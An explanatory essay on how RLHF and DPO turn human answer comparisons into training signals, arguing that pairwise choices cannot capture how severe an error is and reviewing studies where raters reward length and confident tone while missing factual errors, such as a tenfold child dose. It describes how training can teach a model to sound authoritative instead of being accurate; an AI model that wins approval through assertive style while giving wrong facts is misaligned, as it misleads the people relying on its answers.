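# How strongly raters prefer an answer and how much is at stake

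## How comparisons between answers train a model

In one stage of training an AI chat model, paid raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The company then adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones raters pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each pick records which answer won, but not how much better it seemed or whether a mistake in it could hurt anyone.

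Suppose a parent asks how much of a fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The leaflet allows 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 180 milligrams. Answer A opens with a kind word about sleepless nights and sets out dose, timing and warning signs under headings, but it gives the dose as 1,800 milligrams, ten times too much. Answer B reads, in full: "180 mg. Wait six hours before another." B is worse only in style, which here means length, formatting, tone and assertiveness, as distinct from what an answer claims or advises. A pharmacist would choose B at once. A rater who is halfway through the day's queue and doesn't have the leaflet could easily choose A, and feel strongly about it.

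### From a choice to a score

Some of the people who developed RLHF for language models had a similar worry. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The usual training, in which a model imitates human-written text, treats important errors, such as made-up facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. The paper addressed this by having people compare whole summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to many kinds of requests and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the template for later chat systems.

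Training starts with a language model that already follows instructions somewhat, because it has learned to imitate demonstrations written by contractors. Raters see a prompt and some of this model's answers to it. Two answers are enough, but Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine at a time and asked them to rank the answers. Each ranking is then split into pairs, so nine answers give 36 pairs. The company trains a second model, the reward model, on these pairs to take a prompt and an answer and output a single score. In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers. A penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point keeps its answers close to the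 kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The method works very well at producing answers that raters prefer. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The step from choices to numbers rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

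Here $x$ is the prompt, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater who sees both answers chooses A. The reward model's score for A is $r(x,A)$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward margin is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the margin. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

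Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known, and the task is to find scores that make them likely. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $y_c$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ for the one the rater rejected. Suppose the rater chose A, the answer with the wrong dose, while the reward model so far scores B higher by 3. The loss is then 3.05, and the update pushes A's score up relative to B's. Once A leads by 3, the loss is down to 0.05. Now suppose that the two answers had differed only in a friendly greeting. With the same choice and the same scores, the loss would again have been 3.05, because the formula has no term for what the answers differ in.

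Many developers now leave out the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the last step of RLHF, which maximizes reward minus a penalty, has an exact solution that can be rearranged to compute an answer's score from the chat model itself. The score is $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The exact solution contains another term that is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts these scores into the loss above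 and trains the chat model on the raters' choices in a single stage. It gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model currently orders it, so a choice about a greeting can easily outweigh a choice about a dose.

### Five things behind one choice

When a rater picks answer A, that choice adds one win for A to the data. At least five facts affect how much that win should count.

Preference strength is how much better the rater feels A is than B. Rating interfaces often collect it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, Lambert describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, with a strong preference for one answer at each end, and notes that the reward model was trained only on the direction of the preference. This leaves ordinal feedback, which records which answer the rater preferred but not by how much. The loss may matter little for predicting preferences.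 *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, measured how much choices, scores and written comments each help recover the raters' overall preference in one public dataset, and found that choices alone provide most of the information. But if raters prefer A and A gives the wrong dose, a model that predicts their preferences perfectly still ranks A first.

Agreement among raters is the share of them who would make the same choice. It is lower than someone new to the field might expect. The raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report a similar 72%, and they usually collected only one label per comparison, so the label could depend on who happened to be rating. In one pair they identified as hard, four raters chose a summary with an inaccuracy and three chose an accurate one that missed the gist of the post.

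The Bradley–Terry model turns agreement among raters into a margin that is easy to mistake for strength of preference. If 73% of raters choose A, the margin that fits best is 1; if 95% do, it is 3. A panel in which 95% slightly prefer tidy headings therefore produces a bigger margin than a split panel in which the minority is horrified by the dose. Reward models do not reliably track agreement either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements in two datasets and found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight. Wordiness was the most common source of disagreement. Reward models trained on the same data gave disputed pairs margins similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed.

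Small differences can also produce lopsided votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict, enough to turn an expected 70% win rate into 76%. The researchers suggest that near-copies share almost everything, so the few details that differ decide the vote. The scores are for whole models, averaged over many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesise that the result extends to reward models. This is plausible because a reward model often trains on two answers from the same chat model.

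A rater's confidence is how sure the rater is of having chosen correctly. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters for their confidence on a nine-point scale, but trained on the choice alone. When they tried dropping the unsure labels, the reward model got worse. Confidence depends on the rater as well as on the answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) formalizes this by giving the chance of a correct label as $\sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality and $\beta$ is the rater's ability (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO). A rater with zero ability is right half the time, however large the difference. The same rater may be good at judging tone and have almost no ability to judge paediatric doses. A rater can also be sure of a choice without caring much about it, as when a copy editor is certain that one comma is better placed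 than another.

Severity is how bad the result is if someone acts on a given error, and it is the same whether or not a rater notices the error. The InstructGPT project shows how information about severity can be lost in training. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the project put helpfulness first in training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Raters also used yes-or-no flags, including one for harmful advice, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings.

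Stakes are the expected cost of an error, which brings in how the answer gets used:

$$\text{stakes} = \text{chance that someone acts on the error} \times \text{severity} \times \text{number of people affected}$$

In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert traces the idea of weighing an outcome by its probability to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662. For the two faults in the opening pair, suppose that one unit of severity is the annoyance of reading one brusque reply, and that each answer goes to 1,000 parents. All the numbers are invented.

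| Fault | Chance that it takes effect | Severity | People | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose in answer A | 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Curt tone in answer B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even though most parents in this sketch check the leaflet or balk at the volume of syrup, the wrong dose still does 500 times as much expected harm as the curt tone. Every figure here is debatable, but the chance of a parent giving the wrong dose would have to fall to one in ten thousand for the two faults to do equal expected harm.

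An error can be severe even when little is at stake. If the same wrong dose appears in a line of dialogue in a short story, it is just as severe, but the stakes drop to almost nothing because hardly anyone doses a child from a short story. Raters usually cannot tell how an answer will be used. Ouyang and colleagues at first had raters mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because the judgement took too much speculation about how people would use the text. That is a good reason not to ask raters about stakes, but a weaker reason not to ask about severity, since to judge severity they only have to suppose that somebody follows the advice.

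### How much training still rests on human comparisons

Lambert writes in the textbook that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The August 2026 survey finds that most large training pipelines rely mainly on binary preference labels, whatever their source. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it engages workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. It also describes the aim of the later training as behaviour in line with a written constitution, so raters' choices are not the only standard.

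Automatic checks have replaced preferences where a program can establish the right answer, as in mathematics, code that has to pass tests, and instructions such as "write only in lower case". Preferences are still used for questions without a right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. A single comparison between answers to the parent's question covers both the dose, which has a right answer, and the wording, which does not.

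Many teams that cannot afford human raters now use AI graders, which are language models that judge other models' answers. These graders have biases of their own. A newer approach gives the grader a rubric, a list of specific criteria that are each worth points. *C2* (2026) describes the use of rubrics as training rewards for open-ended tasks and notes that most of these rubrics come from human annotators or companies' proprietary models.

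Training with rubrics often still relies on human comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics for judging long research reports, and it earns its main reward when a rubric scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains a rubric writer and an AI judge together, also on pairs labelled with the preferred answer. If the raters had preferred the warm answer with 1,800 milligrams in it, a rubric that gave more points for warmth than for the dose would have earned the reward.

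## Why choices alone cannot show which errors matter most

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no amount of ordinal feedback can guarantee that a training algorithm will learn that doses matter more than greetings. Their theorem is about a single developer with consistent preferences, so the result would hold even if raters never disagreed or made a mistake.

Their example compares two models on three prompts. On a medical prompt, model A gives sound advice while model B makes a dangerous error, and the developer values that improvement at 100. B's answers to the other two prompts are better written, and the developer values each of those improvements at 0.2. A is ahead by 99.6 in total value, but a record of choices includes only which model won each prompt, so it puts B ahead by two to one.

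### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum start from preferences over whole models, because a developer releases a whole model and has to live with all its answers. If those preferences satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the value of a model $\pi$ to the developer is a sum over prompts:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

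Here $r(x,y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is again the probability that the model writes it. A choice between two answers to the same prompt shows which one has the larger $r$. Multiplying every value at one prompt by 100 changes no choice, because the better answer is still better, but it makes the prompt count 100 times as much in the sum.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could always find a developer's favourite attainable model from choices alone, and that only two models are attainable. Model 1 gives the right dose of fever medicine but writes a curt birthday message. Model 2 writes a lovely birthday message but gets the dose wrong. One developer runs a pharmacy helpline and values the right dose at 100 and the lovely message at 1. Another sells a tool for writing dialogue and has these values reversed. Both prefer the right dose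 to the wrong one and the lovely message to the curt one, so their datasets are identical and the algorithm must return the same model to both. But the first developer favours model 1 and the second favours model 2, so one of them gets the wrong model. So no such algorithm exists, and collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the two developers' labels would still be identical.

The theorem applies to RLHF and DPO, and also to methods that weight pairs by strength of preference but estimate that strength with a reward model trained on choices. It is a worst-case result. An algorithm that counts every win equally will still suit some developers well, but the theorem doesn't show how many. Developers can also supply the missing weights in some other way, as Whitfill and Slocum do by asking raters how much they would be willing to pay.

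### Why it matters which models are attainable

The proof allowed only two models. If there were a third that gave the right dose and also wrote the lovely message, both developers would want it, and their choices would be enough to identify it. The same is true of any number of prompts. If a developer could improve the answer to each prompt without affecting the others, the best model would give the preferred answer to every prompt, no matter how much each one counted.

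*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* defends learning from choices on similar grounds. It argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. The right order is enough for picking the best of ten drafts of one reply, but not when improving one reply makes another worse. If the medical fix drops from 100 to 1 and each style fix rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the medical fix is still the largest of the three, but the two style fixes now add up to 1.8 and outweigh it.

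The paper also recommends having raters compare answers to different prompts, which would reveal a little more. If a rater ranks the wrong dose below the curt birthday message and the right dose above the lovely one, we learn that the gap between the two doses is bigger than the gap between the two messages, but not whether it is twice as big or two thousand times as big.

Two things limit which models training can reach in practice. The first is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as equivalent to allowing only models within a certain distance of it. Under such a limit, more drift on birthday messages leaves less for doses. Larger improvements justify more drift. If a model starts out equally likely to write either of two answers, the exact solution behind DPO (with $\beta = 1$) raises the probability of the better one to 55% when it is worth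 0.2 more, and to practically 100% when it is worth 100 more. The second limit is that the network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, so a change that improves answers to one prompt can make answers to another worse.

Theoretical work often sets the second limit aside. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that a model can produce the best mix of answers at every prompt, and note that the derivation of DPO assumes this too. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, drop the assumption and construct a small example in which DPO fails. Three answers to a prompt are worth 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$, and writes the answers with probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$, so making the first answer more likely makes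 the second less likely. If most comparisons in the data are between the first answer and the third, training raises $\theta$ to fit them. The second answer, the best of the three, then becomes less likely, and the average value of the model's answers falls below its starting level.

Gopalan and colleagues assumed unlimited data generated exactly according to the Bradley–Terry model, so noise isn't the cause. When a model cannot fit every comparison, how it trades them off depends on how often each pair appears in the data. A dataset with a thousand comparisons about tone for every one about doses can therefore lead the model to fit tone at the expense of doses, even if everyone involved thinks doses matter more.

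### The items that got worse in a DPO run

Whitfill and Slocum looked for such compromises in an actual DPO run. They tracked the loss on 100 validation items, each a pair of answers with a recorded choice. The average loss fell as usual, but 27% of the items ended with a higher loss than at the start, and on some the loss rose throughout training. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training trades some prompts off against others arbitrarily, because the data don't show which trades anyone would want.

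A DPO run normally starts with a model identical to its frozen reference copy, so every answer scores 0 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss on a pair can end above that only if the model comes to score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. So "27% got worse" means that the trained model ranked 73% of the pairs correctly, about as often as the InstructGPT raters agreed with each other.

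Some of the 27 items may just have had labels that most people would disagree with. The labellers whom Whitfill and Slocum hired for their own dataset agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small test set. That rate implies that each labeller had about a 79% chance of siding with the majority, if the chance was the same for every labeller and every pair. With labels that noisy, a model that moved towards the majority's answer on all 100 items would still show a rising loss on about 21 of them.

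Other items may be failures to generalise rather than real trade-offs, meaning that more data on similar prompts could have fixed them without making anything else worse. A more direct test would be to add the 27 items to the training data and check whether their losses fall only when other losses rise.

Damage can also go undetected in the loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can widen this gap while making the preferred answer less likely. This could have happened to some of the other 73 items. The run is compatible with trade-offs but is weak evidence for them. The limits on parameters and drift are a better reason to expect them, and the theorem doesn't depend on the run.

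### What Bradley–Terry scores measure instead

In the proof, each developer always picks the better answer, so the choices don't show how much better it is. Real raters waver and disagree, and a Bradley–Terry model uses how often they prefer one answer over another to estimate a margin between the two. If these margins were proportional to the difference in value, they would show how much better one answer is.

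Suppose that 90% of raters reject an answer because of its curt tone. In another pair, 55% notice a dangerous error and reject the answer that contains it, while the other 45% prefer that answer. The best-fitting margin is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the share who reject the answer divided by the share who don't:

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20 \qquad\qquad \log\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20$$

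The margin in scores is eleven times as large for tone as for the dangerous error, so a language model trained on these scores earns eleven times as much reward for fixing its tone as for fixing the error.

More attentive raters would help only up to a point. Whitfill and Slocum compare an obvious spelling mistake with obviously dangerous medical advice, both of which nearly everyone rejects. If "nearly everyone" means 99%, the margins are the same:

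| Fault | Share of raters who reject it | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error that is hard to spot | 55% | 0.20 |
| Curt tone | 90% | 2.20 |
| Obvious typo | 99% | 4.60 |
| Obvious danger | 99% | 4.60 |

The size of the panel also limits how large a margin it can show. If 999 of 1,000 raters reject an answer, the margin is 6.9, only about three times the margin for the curt tone. For the margins to match the 500-fold difference in stakes between the tenfold dose and the curt reply, the raters who reject the dose would have to outnumber the rest by a factor with 478 digits.

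Margins are least reliable where agreement is highest. If the share of raters who reject an answer falls from 99% to 98%, the margin drops from 4.60 to 3.89, whereas a fall from 55% to 54% moves it by only 0.04. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* advises comparing answers that are fairly close in quality. That is sensible statistically, but it leaves out comparisons between an answer that gives a safe dose and one that gives a dangerous dose, because their quality differs so much.

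This objection is much older than language models. In the 1920s educators graded handwriting on scales based on the principle that two differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, the psychologist Thurstone showed that this holds only when all the specimens are equally hard to judge. In his example, 71% of judges would notice each of two gaps in quality, even though one gap was 50% larger, because the handwriting in the larger gap was harder to judge. He also doubted that English compositions were uniform enough for the principle to apply. Chatbot answers probably aren't either, because they can differ in anything from headings, which anyone can see, to doses, which few people can check.

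Some recent work nonetheless defines the strength of a preference by how many people would share it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. A rater who followed this guideline would have to record a stronger preference against an answer with an obvious typo than against one recommending an overdose that most people would miss.

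Most datasets don't even contain the choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum point out that each pair is typically compared only once, and a single label cannot show whether 55% or 99% of raters would have agreed with it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* contrasts the typical reward modelling dataset, which has half as many comparisons as answers, with Chatbot Arena, which has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so that each model appears in over 26,000 on average.

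Reward models can learn from one label per pair because they represent each answer by a set of features and pool evidence across answers with similar features. Thousands of curt replies, each judged once, can together show that 90% of raters dislike curtness. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that, with enough data, this method recovers the true scores up to a constant, provided that raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and that scores change smoothly with the features. Pooling therefore makes having only one label per pair less of a problem, at least for tone. The smoothness assumption is less plausible for doses, where one extra zero can make a safe answer dangerous.

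### When choice frequencies do reveal value

Defenders of Bradley–Terry can reasonably reply to the theorem that the two developers' data will differ if people waver less when the difference in value is larger. Suppose the pharmacy's developer values the right dose at 2 and the lovely message at 1, and the dialogue company's developer has the opposite values. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the pharmacy's developer picks the right dose 88% of the time and the lovely message 73% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for the other developer. With enough repeated choices, an algorithm could tell the two apart. Gölz and colleagues explicitly grant that many Bradley–Terry comparisons from one set of values would be enough to recover those values, up to a constant, and therefore the best option.

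The reply assumes what economists call a random utility model. In it, every answer has a fixed true value, and a rater perceives that value plus some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry corresponds to errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The errors must also have the same spread for every answer, the condition Thurstone thought unlikely to hold for compositions.

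Choice frequencies carry some information about value. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes many experiments in which people pick the brighter light or the louder sound more reliably as the difference grows. The pattern also holds for favourite colours and for gambles. But the paper adds that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the errors, and that nobody can check those assumptions directly because utility is unobservable.

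Without such assumptions, even the direction of a preference is uncertain. A person can choose $x$ over $y$ most of the time even though $y$ is worth more to them on average, if $x$ usually seems slightly better and $y$ occasionally seems far better. For example, a rater may usually enjoy the kind words in an answer but occasionally spot the tenfold dose and recoil. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can sometimes reveal which option is worth more to a person on average, because people tend to decide faster when the difference seems larger to them. That would help with a rater who recoils quickly, but not with one who never sees the dose, because the method recovers the values that raters perceive.

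The random-utility defence is weakest for errors that raters overlook. The model works only if mistakes of perception average out, but when most raters miss the same extra zero, they err in the same direction. Adding more raters then makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The defence is much more plausible for two wordings of an apology, where raters can see everything that matters and only have to judge how much better one reads.

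Combining choices from different people requires a further condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models whose input omits something that affects the choices, such as who made them. If the resulting variation is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, the learned scores generally rank answers by their average value. Otherwise, the scores follow the share of comparisons that each answer wins, so an answer that most people slightly prefer can score higher even if a minority has much more to lose from it.

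Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are U.S. aid for low-income students. To use invented numbers, if 80% of students lose 1 unit of value from an answer that mentions the grants and 20% gain 50, the answer is worth 9.2 on average, but it loses the vote by four to one and gets a margin of −1.39. The researchers warn that catering to the people who feel most strongly could be quite dangerous, and they don't conclude that extreme preferences should always win.

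Giving raters different instructions can cause the same problem as using different raters. In one public dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on the combined data, which did not record which standard the raters had applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

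A better algorithm cannot fully solve the problem of pooled choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average value without some information about who made each choice. Gölz and colleagues quantify the loss when each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time, and contributes one comparison. For any training method, there are then populations for which it achieves at most about 40% of the average value it could have achieved if it had known what each answer was worth to everyone.

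Asking each rater to compare more than two answers helps somewhat. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairs alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that recovering it requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked enough answers at a time for this, but training used their rankings only as pairs.

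## Why raters react to tone and overlook errors

A rater can see within seconds that an answer is curt. Discovering that it gives ten times the right dose takes longer, because the rater has to doubt the number, look up the dose in the leaflet and do the multiplication. The time raters take varies a lot. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers to hard questions, while those in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) took 45 seconds per choice.

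### What lowers an overall score

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what goes into a rater's overall judgement. One group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A different group used a checklist to mark whether each of ten kinds of error was present in the same answers: harmful content, poor grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring format instructions, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the request (which the paper calls inconsistency) and self-contradiction. Because the groups were separate, the checklist couldn't remind the scorers to look for errors. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

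Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the first group's scores from the second group's marks:

$$\text{overall score} \approx b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the markers found error $k$ in an answer and 0 if they didn't, $w_k$ is the number of points the error takes off the score, and $b$ is the score of an answer with no errors. The weights come from a Lasso regression, which sets a weight to zero when the evidence for it is weak. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal lowered the score by far the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

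The small weight on factual errors could mean that the scorers noticed them and didn't mind, or that they missed them. The weight may also be small partly because the markers often disagreed about what counted as a factual error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 for refusal but only 0.64 for factual errors, and a regression tends to underestimate the weight of anything that people mark unreliably. The marks also ignore severity. A wrong colour in a product description and a tenfold dose would each count as one factual error, so the weight is an average over errors that were probably mostly harmless.

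The experiment was too small to measure how the most serious errors affect ratings. Harmfulness got no weight, but fewer than 1% of answers were marked harmful. With the usual form of the Lasso penalty, at the strength Hosking and colleagues report, an error found in 1% of answers gets weight only if it lowers the score by more than one point out of five. The lack of weight therefore doesn't show that raters are indifferent to harm.

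To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues put an answer to a completely different prompt in some pairs. Raters scored it below the other answer over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But the markers also recorded more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then colours their judgement of each error. If so, giving people a checklist of errors helps less than one would hope.

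### How confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone directly. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly. Other hidden instructions told the models to use complex or simple language. As before, one group scored the resulting 1,500 answers and another marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

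Changing the tone could also change how many errors the answers actually contained, so the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for hesitant ones.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in the hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers were misled by the hesitant tone and marked more errors in those answers. Complex answers also contained fewer factual errors, so complexity would have been a useful cue, but the crowdworkers' marks hardly changed with it.

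Across the answers, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. This alone doesn't show that tone raises scores, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The hidden instructions are better evidence. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher, and those written under the hesitant instruction scored lowest. But the hesitant instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which could partly explain the low scores, since raters strongly dislike refusals. The comparison of error counts is more convincing because it leaves refusals out.

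The researchers acknowledge that their checks aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for. The models also date from 2023, and current models' factual errors are probably rarer and harder to spot, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found the same effect of confident wording in a different task, in which people read a model's explanation and judged how likely its answer was to be correct. Their confidence was lowest when the explanation used phrases such as "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for confident wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

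### Missing an error or excusing it

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, offer the best evidence on whether raters miss errors or excuse them. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer, with different lengths and deliberate errors. They then checked and edited the answers by hand. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while the major ones included bad advice. One answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

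Crowdworkers and a panel of 20 experts compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, which follows the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
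| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors beats a short correct one 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 31% for the experts. The crowdworkers were also almost indifferent between several minor errors and several major ones in answers of the same length. Their implied win rate for the answer with minor errors was 51%, compared with 68% for the experts.

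Wu and Aji then asked the crowdworkers about accuracy separately. Short correct answers received a rating of 963, and short answers with several major errors received 955. Workers who had noticed the errors but forgiven them because they liked a long answer should have penalized them here. The problem with the coffee advice is hard to miss for anyone who reads it, so I suspect that many of these workers read only parts of the answers.

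The interface made raters wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers at four words a second takes 50 seconds.

The expert figures are rough. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, and they qualified by having a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which doesn't guarantee knowledge of a specialist subject such as pharmacy. Companies also screen and train their raters more than a crowdwork site does. Hosking and colleagues think that trained raters with the right incentives would reduce the problem, and the experts' results support this view.

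More recent work shows a gap between what people say they want and what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants stated their priorities and then scored models' answers to their own prompts. Participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness. Yet of the twelve features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest association with scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

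The participants also thought longer answers were more factual and informative. They may have been partly right, since longer answers usually contain more information. Chen and colleagues measured features of the text but didn't check whether its claims were true, so their results can't show how many errors the participants missed.

### Two explanations from psychology

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) describe attribute substitution, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost unrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, apparently because students used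 their dating lives to judge their overall happiness.

Raters find it hard to tell whether the dose is right but easy to tell whether the answer sounds as if a knowledgeable person wrote it. Placing two answers side by side doesn't make the dose any easier to check, but it may make tone even easier to judge, because the contrast is obvious. Attribute substitution therefore predicts that tone will still influence raters in side-by-side comparisons.

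A second theory gives more reason for optimism about comparisons. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the bigger one. The difference between these two averages was only marginally significant, but the reversal between judging the dictionaries together and judging them separately was clear.

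Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. When people can compare options, they give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge in isolation. Hsee (1998) later concluded that people judging an option on its own often rely on what is easy to evaluate rather than what is important. If so, comparing answers side by side should shift raters' attention from tone towards content.

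In the dose example, comparing the answers isn't enough to identify the error. Students knew that more entries are better, so they could compare the dictionaries and tell which to prefer. A rater who sees 1,800 milligrams in one answer and 180 in the other can tell that at least one is wrong but not which, and so has a good reason to look up the dose. If both answers give the same wrong dose, or only one mentions a dose, the rater has no discrepancy to notice.

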